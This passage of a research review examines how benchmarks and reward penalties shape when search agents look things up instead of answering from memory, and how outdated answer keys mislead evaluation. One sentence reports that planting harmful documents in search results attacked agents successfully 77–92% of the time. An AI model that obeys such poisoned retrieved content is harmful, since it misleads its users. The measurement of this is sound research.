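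*LiveSearchBench* also compared memory with search on six older static benchmarks. A model that answered several times from memory often did as well as one that searched and answered once. This comparison favours memory, because only one of the several attempts from memory had to be correct, while search had a single attempt. It does show how many of the answers a model could produce without searching. All the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones would remember more.

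A third benchmark of recent facts, *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows a drop of similar size but ranks the models differently. A group of AI agents wrote its 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, whose answers depend on facts from 2026. One agent collected the facts and wrote the questions, another removed unreliable claims and well-known facts, and a third looked for shortcuts in the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without them, and 38.3% and 14.0% on the Chinese questions.

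Three models in that study also have published BrowseComp scores. All three scored lower on the study's English questions, but their order did not change: Qwen3.5-397B fell from 69.0% to 42.0%, GLM-5 from 62.0% to 39.2%, and DeepSeek v3.2 from 51.4% to 23.0%. DeepSeek v3.2 had beaten GLM-5 by nine points on LiveBrowseComp but trailed it by sixteen on these questions, so the largest reversal in the LiveBrowseComp ranking may depend on the test's settings.

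The drop on EvoBrowseComp is also harder to interpret. People solved only 22% of its questions within two hours, and only 87.8% of a sample passed all the human quality checks. The limit of 40 tool calls also had a large effect, and a fixed limit can make the more persistent version of an agent look like the worse searcher. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% at its "high" reasoning setting but 16.5% at "max", where it exceeded the limit on about three-quarters of the English questions.

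### When the answer key is out of date

Remembering an answer saves an agent effort on BrowseComp, and when a benchmark's answer key is outdated, an agent can lose a point by looking up the current answer. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this could happen in five widely used datasets: TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, retrieved current answers from the web in July 2025, and compared these with the answer keys and with the responses of eight models.

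Let y be the answer in the key, y* the current answer and ŷ the model's answer. The study defines three measures over the time-sensitive questions:

- The dataset drift score is the share of questions for which y ≠ y*.
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share for which ŷ = y* but ŷ ≠ y, so that the model loses a point for a correct answer.
- The temporal alignment gap is the share for which ŷ = y* minus the share for which ŷ = y.

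One question in SelfAware asks for the most populated country in the world. The key has China, but the correct answer is now India. The question therefore adds to the drift score whatever the model answers, while the other two measures depend on the response:

| Model's answer | Mark on the benchmark | Adds to the misleading rate | Effect on the alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Wrong | Yes | +1 |
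| China | Correct | No | −1 |
| United States | Wrong | No | 0 |

The two parts of the alignment gap cancel out on questions where the answer key is still right. The gap therefore equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which a model gains a point for an outdated answer. It can be zero even when both are substantial, if they are equal.

Between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of the time-sensitive answers were out of date. The misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24% across models and datasets. Both rates cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a model's score for a whole dataset is smaller.

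The drift figures are probably too high. Human reviewers judged that about 10% of the retrieved answers did not match the evidence behind them. If each of those errors produced a false mismatch with a key that was still right, the true figure for Natural Questions would be about 15%. The 64% figure for BoolQ is also odd, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and random guesses would disagree with the key only half the time. Some of that 64% must come from how the study retrieved or matched answers.

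The highest misleading rate may also be too high. On Natural Questions, the key seemed outdated for 24.19% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini gave the retrieved answer on almost all of them (24.06% of the total). That is implausibly good for a model released in July 2024. Jiang and colleagues used the same model to extract current answers from web pages, so part of the agreement may come from GPT-4o-mini making the same mistakes in both tasks.

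None of the eight models was a search agent, and an agent that searched well would lose more points than most of them did. If 15% of the benchmark's answers to time-sensitive questions are outdated and a lookup finds the current answer 97% of the time, the agent would lose points for correct answers on about 14.6% of those questions. An agent that remembered only the old answers would lose none of those points.

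Frozen documents can have a similar effect. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B had an alignment gap of +2.67 points, meaning that its answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the answer key. With the passage, the gap was −12.22 points, so its answers matched the key more often. A benchmark that has agents search an old copy of the web and scores them against equally old answers could therefore favour agents that look things up and still train them to give outdated answers.

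SimpleQA and BrowseComp largely avoid the problem by using questions about facts that should not change. But the older datasets remain popular, and Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each received more than 1,000 citations in 2024.

### Measuring recall openly

A defender of static benchmarks can reply that recall is worth measuring, as long as it is labelled as recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025), the paper behind the Artificial Analysis recall test, argues that a model with more knowledge needs fewer slow and expensive tool calls. It also argues that such a model searches better, because writing a good query requires understanding the terms and abbreviations in the request. On this view, the closed-book results on BrowseComp show a labelling problem, because the models' knowledge is real and useful but a reader of the leaderboard would mistake it for skill at searching.

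Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) tests memory and search separately. The memory test has 2,104 questions answerable from Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The search test has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same search tool. One question asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers from the 1960 Olympics. Because the two tests are scored separately, the December 2025 results show that Gemini's improvement was larger in search than in memory. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35% fewer on the memory test.

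The suite does not fully separate memory from search. Its headline figure, on which Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%, averages both tests with two others, so a developer can raise it by improving either memory or search. The question about the boxers also concerns facts that will never change, and a model might remember some of the birth years. A high search score shows that an agent can look things up, but it doesn't show that the agent would do so when a remembered answer was out of date.

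AA-Omniscience avoids this overlap by testing recall alone, without tools. Its net score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of wrong ones, p the number that are only partly correct, and a the number of questions the model declines to answer. In the first results, from November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Twelve months later Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, on a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

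The latest results show why the penalty matters. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right and declined to answer the rest. With a net score of 54, that implies about 59% correct answers and only 5% wrong ones. If each model searched exactly when it didn't commit to an answer, Gemini would search on about 36% of the questions and Claude on about 10%, but Claude would still give more than four times as many wrong answers from memory. The models' real search habits may be quite different from this assumption.

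The size of the penalty also affects what developers learn from the score. A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. If, as before, a lookup costs one cent and is right 97% of the time, and an error costs a dollar, an agent with a search tool should answer from memory only when that is at least 96% reliable. To set the same threshold without tools, the benchmark would have to subtract 24 times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one. A developer who tuned a model to the present score and then gave it a search tool could end up with an agent that answers from memory far too often.

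The test also provides little evidence about outdated knowledge. Recent sources were favoured, but fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information that first became available in 2025.

A benchmark can also give credit for memory without letting it replace search. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Search*, built 200 questions around a modified copy of Wikipedia. One asks for the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes. The intended path runs from Kane to his brother, to the brother's stepmother, and then to her husband. The researchers masked the names so that an agent can discover each person only by visiting the previous page in the path. If the agent misses a page, they ask the model separately whether it already knew the missing link. An agent that searches for part of the path and remembers the rest gets extra credit for efficiency.

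The benchmark also scores whether an agent declines to answer when it lacks evidence, and whether irrelevant search results make it miss an answer it could give from clean evidence. Scoring these separately would help explain the collapse that Fan and colleagues observed, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent was misled or refused to guess.

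## Whether rewarding fewer lookups weakens the habit of checking

A benchmark that measures checking badly does harm only if it changes how developers build agents. The claim that it does has four premises:

1. Static benchmarks reward agents for skipping lookups.
2. Developers select or train agents to score well on such benchmarks.
3. Agents that learn to skip lookups for fixed facts also skip them for facts that can change.
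4. Users then get more stale answers.

The lookup rule supports the first premise whenever cost counts towards the score, or whenever a model's memory matches the answer key more often than its lookups do. How much users are harmed depends on what they ask, but relying on memory alone certainly produces some stale answers, as it did on the questions about recent medical reversals. The remaining disputes are over what developers do and whether skipping lookups for one kind of fact spreads to other kinds.

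### What developers train agents to do

Launch reports now feature cost per task, which gives companies a reason to care about it. Researchers have published several training methods designed to cut tool calls, some of them from industry. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* has authors at Huawei, and *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came out of its lead author's internship at ByteDance. These papers show that companies are interested in the problem, but not that any commercial assistant was trained this way.

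Other evidence points the other way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, requires at least two successful tool calls before its search agent can earn a reward, so that training favours looking things up over relying on memory. OpenAI instructed o4-mini to err towards searching too much rather than too little. Chatbots have also been searching more over time.

A developer who doesn't care about any leaderboard may also train on frozen answers because live search is expensive. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts at each and three searches per attempt, would take 720,000 searches and cost over $500. At the $10 per 1,000 searches that Anthropic and OpenAI charge, it would cost $7,200. Many researchers therefore let their agents search a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

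### Rewarding correct answers alone

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each training question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A common method called GRPO compares the attempts at a question with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage

A = (r − m) / σ

where r is its reward, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Training strengthens whatever the model did in attempts with a positive advantage.

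Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model attempts a hard question eight times. It searches in four attempts and gets three right, then answers from memory in four and gets one right. The mean reward m and standard deviation σ are both 0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The attempts with a search average +0.5 and those without average −0.5, so the model learns to search more. If all eight attempts at an easy question succeed, every advantage is zero, and the model doesn't learn to skip unnecessary searches. The habit of searching that it learned on hard questions can then spread to easy ones, because training on the easy ones does not discourage it.

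When Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded only correct answers in *SAAS*, attempts without any search nearly vanished within 50 training steps. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, to about half. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, a 7-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems with Python went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8. The paper's explanation amounts to the lookup rule with c = 0. When calls carry no penalty, a tool is worth using even if it raises the chance of a right answer by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The paper warns that its results may not carry over from Python to search engines.

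So training on static questions doesn't by itself make agents stop searching. But most of these experiments used small models, which can answer few of the questions from memory. A much larger model may answer many training questions more reliably from memory than by searching, and the same reward would then teach it to search less.

Even small models don't all respond in the same way. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists answering without a needed search as one fault of agents rewarded only for correct answers. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents trained with two existing methods issued fewer distinct queries as training went on, but they may have repeated queries more rather than searched less.

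### Charging a fixed price for each search

To reduce needless searches, Tang and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from the agent's reward for each search it made. Searches fell sharply, but accuracy dropped below that of an agent rewarded only for correct answers, and training collapsed near step 250. The researchers attribute the failure to the agent skipping searches it needed.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, tested a similar penalty on a model with 3 billion parameters. A correct answer earned 1 − 0.05·n, where n is the number of searches, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Compared with an agent rewarded only for correct answers, the penalised agent made 0.77 searches per question instead of 1.64, and its accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.2%. When it skipped the search, it was right only 36% of the time. Asked which designer is famous for red-soled shoes, it answered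 Alexander McQueen from memory. (It is Christian Louboutin.)

GRPO can magnify even a penalty of 0.05. If all eight attempts at the easy question are correct and four of them used one search, the rewards are 1 and 0.95, so m is 0.975 and σ is 0.025. The attempts without a search have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as for right and wrong answers to the hard question. The size of the penalty therefore makes almost no difference on questions that the model always gets right. This may help explain why a penalty five times as large cut searches only from 0.77 to 0.67.

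The choice of training questions may also have contributed. Lin and colleagues balanced them so that the model could already answer half from memory at least half the time. On the test questions, even a version trained to work without search was right only 23% of the time. An agent that learned from the training set how often to search would search too little on the tests.

Fixed penalties don't always fail. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* also subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer, but only after the models had been trained on correctness alone. Tool use fell from 5.1 rounds to 1.7 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 in the 32-billion-parameter model, with little change in accuracy. The timing of the penalty probably matters, although the task was also different, since these models were using Python for mathematics rather than looking up facts.

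### Penalising only unneeded searches

Tang and colleagues' remedy, SAAS, tries to work out which searches the model needed. For each training question, the model makes four attempts with search disabled and four with it enabled. The method then puts the question into one of three classes and sets the penalty for an attempt with N searches:

| Class | Condition | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No search needed | At least two of the four attempts from memory are correct | 0.05·N |
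| Search needed | No attempt from memory is correct, but at least one with search enabled is | 0.05·max(0, N − N_min) |
| Undetermined | Anything else | None |

N_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt with search enabled. The full reward is

R = F1 − penalty, if F1 = 1

R = F1, otherwise

where F1 measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Suppose every attempt from memory fails, and three attempts with search succeed after one, two and four searches. N_min is 1, so they earn 1, 0.95 and 0.85. A wrong answer never incurs a penalty, so the agent can't gain by giving up early on a question it is getting wrong.

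In the first stage of training, the reward is F1 alone, and the agent learns to use the search tool. The penalties begin when accuracy on a separate set of questions stops improving. Applying them from the start cut a 3-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. The method also updates the classes as the model changes. In Tang and colleagues' preliminary experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Fixing the classes before training gave a final accuracy of 42.8%.

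The 7-billion-parameter SAAS agent averaged 48.7% accuracy over seven sets of questions, with 0.97 searches per question. Search-R1, an earlier method that rewards only correct answers, reached 42.9% with 1.25 searches. Search-R1 is a weak baseline for accuracy, because the SAAS team's own agent trained on correctness alone reached 50.2%, though it made 2.94 searches. Compared with that agent, SAAS lost accuracy mostly on questions that require several steps. It scored 53.6% on HotpotQA, down from 57.6%, but both agents scored about 74% on the simpler questions of TriviaQA.

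### Two other ways to teach restraint

AdaSearch separates answering from deciding whether to search. It first trains the model to answer both from memory and with search. It then samples several answers from memory to each training question and labels the model's knowledge as sufficient if at least half contain the reference answer. In a second round of training, the model reasons about whether its knowledge is sufficient, outputs yes or no, and receives a reward for matching the label. The training includes no penalty for searching.

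The resulting agent searched about a third less than one trained on correctness alone, and its accuracy was two points lower. Fewer searches also meant less exposure to malicious pages. When the researchers planted harmful documents in the search results, attacks succeeded 77% of the time, down from 92%. But when the agent judged its knowledge sufficient, that judgement was correct only 45% of the time. Raising the threshold for sufficient knowledge from half of the sampled answers to 90% increased that to 56% and led to a few more searches.

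The method in *Learning When Not to Act*, called EAPO, adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the question. The model makes 16 attempts, at least two of them without tools. If d is the share of attempts that fail, an attempt with c tool calls has its reward multiplied by

d + (1 − d)·exp(−β·(c − c_min))

where c_min is the smallest number of calls in a correct attempt and β sets the strength of the penalty. If all 16 attempts succeed, d is 0 and extra calls can cost an attempt nearly its whole reward. If only one succeeds, d is 15/16, and extra calls can cost it at most a sixteenth. Across three models, EAPO made 18–25% fewer tool calls than ordinary GRPO.

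The table compares each method with the same model trained without a penalty for searching. The last column shows the money saved, at one cent per search, divided by the loss of accuracy. Each team measured accuracy differently, so the accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model size | Accuracy before and after | Searches before and after | Worthwhile if an error costs less than |
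|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS, 7 billion | 50.2%, 48.7% | 2.94, 0.97 | $1.31 |
| SAAS, 3 billion | 46.5%, 45.8% | 2.26, 1.13 | $1.61 |
| AdaSearch, 3 billion | 38.1%, 36.0% | 1.64, 1.08 | 27 cents |
| Fixed penalty, 3 billion | 38.1%, 33.2% | 1.64, 0.77 | 18 cents |
| EAPO, 7 billion | 46.8%, 51.6% | 2.87, 2.08 | (more accurate) |

EAPO's accuracy gain may have little to do with tool use, because the method also changes how heavily individual words count in training. SAAS offers a good trade-off for casual questions. But all of these figures come from benchmarks with answers that don't change.

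### What frozen answers hide

SAAS, AdaSearch and EAPO use agreement with a reference answer to decide whether a search was needed. This is reasonable for a fixed fact, but if the fact can change, agreement shows only that the model's memory matches the answer key, and both may be out of date. In the notation of the lookup rule, these methods estimate k and assume that s is 1. Chen and colleagues mention outdated knowledge as a reason to give an agent a search tool, but their reward does not test for it.

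The effect can be worse than a missing signal. SAAS and AdaSearch both train on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to search. Suppose a question asks who holds some office, the answer key and the stored Wikipedia both name the holder in 2018, and someone else took over in 2022. SAAS would treat the question as follows:

| What the model remembers | Class | What earns the full reward |
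|---|---|---|
| The 2018 holder | No search needed | Naming the 2018 holder without searching |
| The current holder | Search needed | Searching, then naming the 2018 holder |

A model trained on older data learns to answer from memory without checking, while one trained on newer data keeps searching but learns to favor old pages over its own more recent information.

Such questions are a minority, though not a negligible one. Zhang and colleagues audited Search-R1's training data, which comes from the same two datasets, and found that 12.75% of the items were time-sensitive and had outdated reference answers. Their solution is to train agents to search about 3,600 documents describing fictional people and organisations. No model can know these facts beforehand, so the agent has to search, and the answer key always matches the documents. But invented facts don't change either. An agent trained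 on them learns to search when it remembers nothing, which is different from checking an answer it remembers well.

Up-to-date answer keys would help, and any of the three methods could use them. A model that answered with the previous officeholder from memory would then be marked wrong, and SAAS would class the question as needing a search. But the labels would still depend on hindsight. In the earlier example, about 90% of officeholders are still in place a year after the model's cutoff. If the model remembers them all, AdaSearch would label its knowledge as sufficient for those 90% and insufficient for the rest. A model that can't tell which officeholders have changed would match the most labels by always judging its knowledge sufficient. It would then never check an officeholder, even though it usually should under the lookup rule.

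SAAS could produce the same result. Its penalty for a needless search is small, but GRPO can give it as much weight as a wrong answer, so the penalties for looking up nine officeholders who haven't changed could outweigh the penalty for getting the one who has changed wrong. A developer who wants an agent to check facts that may have changed would need to label questions by how likely their answers are to have changed, or make wrong answers count for more.

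### When agents learn the wrong cue

An agent might also learn to decide whether to search from superficial features of a question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, for which web search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it had a Python interpreter. In each of several training runs, they attached an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web index reference, to every factual question. They then attached the same cue to mathematics problems to see whether the model would search.

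The cue raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1% on simple arithmetic word problems and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder mathematics. An instruction about how to format the answer had a similar effect on the harder problems. Programming cues attached to mathematics problems in training produced no comparable rise in needless Python calls on factual questions. The model had improved steadily at factual questions but hardly at all at mathematics, so Yang and colleagues suggest that it associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming cues attached to factual questions had little effect on searching.

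The model learned the shortcut when at least 80% of the training questions with the formatting cue were factual, but the effect almost disappeared at 70% or below. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

These cues caused extra searches rather than skipped ones, so the experiment supports the causal claim only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying. If a developer penalises searches while training only on questions whose answers don't change, an agent could learn that short, quiz-like questions need no lookup. It might then skip the lookup when a user asks in the same style who runs a company.

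Yang and colleagues' remedy could further weaken the habit of checking. A second model judges whether each tool call was necessary, and the model being trained loses half the reward for a correct answer for each unnecessary call. This removed almost all of the cue-driven searches on mathematics problems. However, the judge's instructions list double-checking as an example of an unnecessary call, so the judge could easily penalize a lookup to confirm that a remembered officeholder is still in office. If a search costs one cent, this penalty makes sense only when a correct answer is worth two cents.

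### Testing whether the habit carries over

One test in *AdaSearch* comes fairly close to showing whether a penalty affects questions unlike those in training. Lin and colleagues gave their agents questions that nobody can answer and counted a decision to search as correct, because memory could not supply the answer:

| Training method | Decided to search |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 98.5% |
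| Fixed penalty per search | 43.3% |
| Bonus for matching a label fixed before training | 83.6% |
| AdaSearch | 100% |

The agent with the fixed penalty skipped more than half of these searches, so it had clearly not learned to skip only when it knew the answer. Judging from the percentages, the set probably had only 67 questions, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. A better objection is that searching may be the wrong response to an unanswerable question, since search results can lead a model to answer anyway.

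AdaSearch's perfect score is limited evidence that its agent would look up facts that have changed. The agent learned to search when it lacks an answer, and it had no answer to the questions in this test. When a fact has changed, the model still has an outdated answer. The agent is prompted to judge whether its knowledge is sufficient but isn't given the date, so it could follow the prompt well and still skip the lookup.

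Some evidence also suggests that models respond to whether a fact can change. *BlindToChange* (2026) cites an earlier dataset, EverGreenQA, which labels questions by how long their answers stay true, and reports that the label predicts when models retrieve. A penalty on lookups might therefore reduce them mainly for fixed facts, depending on how well models retain this sensitivity through training.

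A researcher could test this by training three copies of one model on the same questions about fixed facts. One copy would earn reward only for correct answers, another would also lose a fixed amount of reward for each search, and the third would use the SAAS reward. The copies would then answer new questions with live search available. Half of these questions would be about fixed facts, and half would be about facts that can change, including some that had changed since the model's knowledge cutoff. The original model should have known both halves equally well at its cutoff, and the questions should avoid words such as "now" and "latest".

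The researcher would compare how far each penalty reduced lookups on the two halves, relative to the copy trained on correctness alone. If lookups fell only for fixed facts, the agent would have learned to skip selectively, and the causal claim would be wrong for that method. If they fell about equally for both, the penalty would have weakened the habit of checking in general. The researcher would need about 290 questions on changeable facts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their lookup rate from 80% to 70%, treating the copies' answers as independent. Each copy would also need several training runs, because a single run can be unusual by chance. A fourth copy, trained with the fixed penalty on a mixture that included recently changed facts, would show whether better training questions are enough to preserve the habit.

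## Which facts can be answered from memory

Telling fixed facts from facts that can change is harder than it sounds, both for people who label questions and for agents deciding whether to search. The lookup rule uses s, the chance that the answer a model learned is still right. This chance depends on how the answer changes as well as how often.

### Five patterns of change

The table applies the rule to one question of each kind, with the same assumptions as before (k = 0.98, q = 0.97, a one-cent lookup and one year since the cutoff).

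| How the answer changes | Question | Look up if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Never, because a definition or the past fixes it | Who was president of Italy in 2000? | (never look up) |
| Slowly, as people break records or revise findings | Which team made the biggest comeback in an NFL game? | 45 cents |
| On a schedule | Which game last won the Spiel des Jahres? | 1 cent, once a new winner is due |
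| Constantly | What is the latest version of a browser with monthly releases? | 1 cent |
| Rarely, but with serious consequences | Must US courts defer to a federal agency's reading of an unclear law? | 70 cents |

An agent can reasonably skip the lookup when asked who the Italian president is. For the NFL comeback record, the decision depends on the user. The Minnesota Vikings took the record in 2022 from a team that had held it for almost thirty years. If the record changes that rarely, an agent can answer a fan from memory, but it should check if the answer will appear in a newspaper. It should nearly always look up the current version of a browser.

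The Spiel des Jahres, a German prize for board games, is awarded once a year, so, as with an election, the agent needs to know whether the next date has passed. Some scheduled changes don't need a lookup. The answer key of Natural Questions names Beijing as the next host of the Winter Olympics. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) updated the answer to Milan, which has also been out of date since the Games of February 2026. The organisers chose the next host, the French Alps, in 2024, so a model trained after that can work out the answer from the date. Mike Tyson's age changes every year, but an agent that remembers his date of birth can calculate it from today's date.

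The legal question concerns the *Chevron* doctrine, which stood for forty years until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A lawyer who relies on an overruled doctrine loses far more than 70 cents, so skipping the lookup is unsound for almost anyone with a practical reason to ask. An agent that sorted facts only by how often they change would wrongly rank this question as safer to answer from memory than the football record.

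### Early labels: FreshQA and evergreen questions

*FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions in four classes. The answers to never-changing questions almost never change, those to slow-changing questions change over several years, and those to fast-changing questions change within a year or less. Questions in the fourth class have false premises, such as what Donald Trump wrote in his first tweet of 2022, a year in which he didn't tweet. The researchers promised to keep the answers current, and in October 2024 the FreshLLMs repository still described weekly updates.

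Later researchers reused the questions and the idea of classes, but the classes are too broad for deciding when to search. For example, "fast-changing" covers both share prices and the winner of an annual prize, but a month-old memory is useless for a share price and usually fine for the prize winner.

Pletenev and colleagues label a question evergreen if its answer stays the same and mutable if it changes. Their dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages. Most came from people testing an AI chat assistant, and linguists labelled them and wrote the answers. The researchers then had to add 1,449 synthetic questions because most of the real ones were mutable. Mutable questions are much rarer in standard benchmarks, though the testers may have been unusually interested in current events. The researchers' classifier marked only about 10% of the questions in six popular datasets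 as mutable. Natural Questions had the highest share, at 18%.

The annotation guide says that the standard depends on the subject, but that in most cases a fact counts as established if it has not changed for 20 to 30 years. As a working rule this is reasonable, but it would have passed the *Chevron* doctrine in 2023. Suppose we know nothing about a fact except that it has held for T years, and that before this all change rates seemed equally plausible. The chance that it holds for another t years is then

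T / (T + t)

For T = 25 and t = 1 this is about 96%, so an agent should check whenever an error costs more than 36 cents. For most facts, we know more than how long they have stayed the same. We know that the answer to who was president of Italy in 2000 can't change, and the same would be true for a more recent year. A court ruling can be overturned however long it has stood.

### Hard cases

The guide gives the largest known star as an example of a difficult question. Stars don't visibly grow from year to year, but astronomers find new ones and remeasure old ones, and the record has changed recently. The annotators therefore treat the answer as mutable. They treat the largest lakes as evergreen because nobody expects to discover a bigger one. A good test for a superlative is whether anyone is still finding new candidates. For a user, the remembered answer is equally out of date if the world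 changed or if only people's knowledge of it did.

The researchers also trained a small classifier, EG-E5, to apply the labels automatically. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.906 on the test questions, where random labels would score 0.637. GPT-4.1 scored 0.807 and the best of the twelve general models, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.875. Part of the classifier's lead probably comes from learning this team's conventions, because the same linguists labelled its training and test questions, whereas the general models saw only ten examples. EG-E5 scored 0.848 on FreshQA, which other people had labelled.

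Superlatives caused many of the classifier's errors. It marked "What is the biggest star in the sky?" as evergreen and a question about the oldest currency as mutable. It mislabeled evergreen questions as mutable, the less serious mistake, about twice as often as it mislabeled mutable questions as evergreen.

Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels. The classifier classified two questions as mutable that the study labels evergreen, and it was arguably right about both. The first is the year of Vesuvius's last eruption. Vesuvius last erupted in 1944 but is still active, so the answer changes rarely but matters a great deal when it does. The second is the number of living elephant species. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature began listing African forest and savanna elephants as separate species, which raised the count from two to three.

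### When the change rate itself changes

*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) classifies questions by recency and stationarity. Recency is the expected time until the answer changes, in twelve classes from "within an hour" to "never". Stationarity is whether that time stays the same in different circumstances. The question of who leads the Olympic medal table is non-stationary, because the answer can change several times a day during the Games but doesn't change between them. Questions about US inflation are also non-stationary, because people need newer figures when the economy is unstable.

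For these questions an average rate is misleading. The formula for s can be written more generally as

s = exp(−R)

where R is the number of changes to expect between the cutoff and today. With a steady rate, R is r·t. Suppose the lead in the medal table changes ten times during each Summer Games and never in between, an average of 2.5 changes a year. Two months after the cutoff, an agent using the average would put s at 0.66. The true value is 1 if there were no Games in those two months and close to 0 if they are in progress.

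The team's dataset, RecencyQA, contains 4,031 questions, of which 1,121 are non-stationary. Llama 3.3 70B estimated the recency of each question 13 times, and the most common answer became the label. If the 13 answers differed but other models labelled the question stationary, the researchers changed the label to non-stationary. Differing answers are weak evidence for that label, because a model's answers may differ just because it can't reliably estimate how often something changes. When graduate students labelled 240 of the questions, their majority label matched the dataset's 76% of the time for recency and 78% for stationarity.

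The best of six models in the main test, Gemma 3 27B, chose the right recency class for 52% of questions and came within one class for 79%. People matched the labels only about three-quarters of the time, so 52% should be judged against that figure instead of 100%. An error of one class is harmless for answers that change very often or almost never, because the right decision about whether to search is the same for both classes. It matters most for answers that change every year or every few years, such as the names of many officeholders.

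Gemma did much worse when circumstances changed. The researchers gave it each non-stationary question with two descriptions of the situation that called for different classes. It was right about 47% of the time on the first and 45% on the second, but right on both for only 14.8% of questions. If the two results were independent, it would have been right on both about 21% of the time. The lower figure suggests that it often gave the same answer in both situations.

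### Three reasons for a wrong or right answer

Most methods for deciding when to search rely on the model's confidence. Confidence has to cover three different situations:

| What the model has in memory | What a well-calibrated model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It never learned the fact | Has low confidence and searches | Usually right |
| It learned the fact, which is still true | Has high confidence and skips the search | Right, at the lowest cost |
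| It learned the fact, which has since changed | Has high confidence and skips the search | Wrong |

A model can also be confident about something it never learned, which is a calibration fault that a static test can expose and a developer can correct. But when a fact has changed since training, even a well-calibrated model can be confidently wrong, because its confidence reflects how well it learned the old answer.

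Suppose an agent receives 1,000 questions about officeholders one year after its cutoff. It learned 800 of the answers and knows exactly which ones, so it answers those from memory and looks up the other 200. If each office changes hands once a decade on average, about 76 of the 800 answers from memory are out of date. The agent could not avoid these errors by better judging which answers it had learned, because it already does that perfectly.

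Pletenev and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence also indicates if an answer is likely to change. They took 400 questions, half of them evergreen (their answers don't change), and compared the evergreen labels with two standard measures of a model's uncertainty. Across eleven models, the correlations were between 0.17 and 0.35, so models were only slightly less certain about answers that change.

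GPT-4o's decisions to search followed the labels much more closely. On the same 400 questions, its searches had a correlation of 0.66 with the human labels and 0.77 with the classifier's predictions, but no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. If it searched on about half of the questions, a correlation of 0.66 means its choice matched the label about 83% of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a commercial assistant can skip lookups selectively. But it comes from one older model, and the study didn't test whether GPT-4o was responding to the facts themselves or to words like "next" and "current".

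### Detecting outdated answers inside the model

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, a paper since retitled *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a separate signal of change in models' internal activations. They wrote 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. Dated records from Wikidata gave the right answer for each year. The researchers sorted the models' responses into five main states, illustrated here with answers from Llama-2 7B, whose cutoff is September 2022:

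| State | Changed since the cutoff? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Head of the Bank of England, 2014 | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism | No | Owner of Dynabook, 2020 | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain, 2026 | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Governor of Pennsylvania, 2024 | Wolf | Shapiro |
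| Confabulation | Yes | Coach of NK Lokomotiva, 2026 | Bilić | Jelavić |

In a stale recall, the model names someone who had left the post before the cutoff, as Tuchel had. In an obsolete-current answer, it names the person who held the post at the cutoff. In a confabulation, it names someone who isn't in the records for that post.

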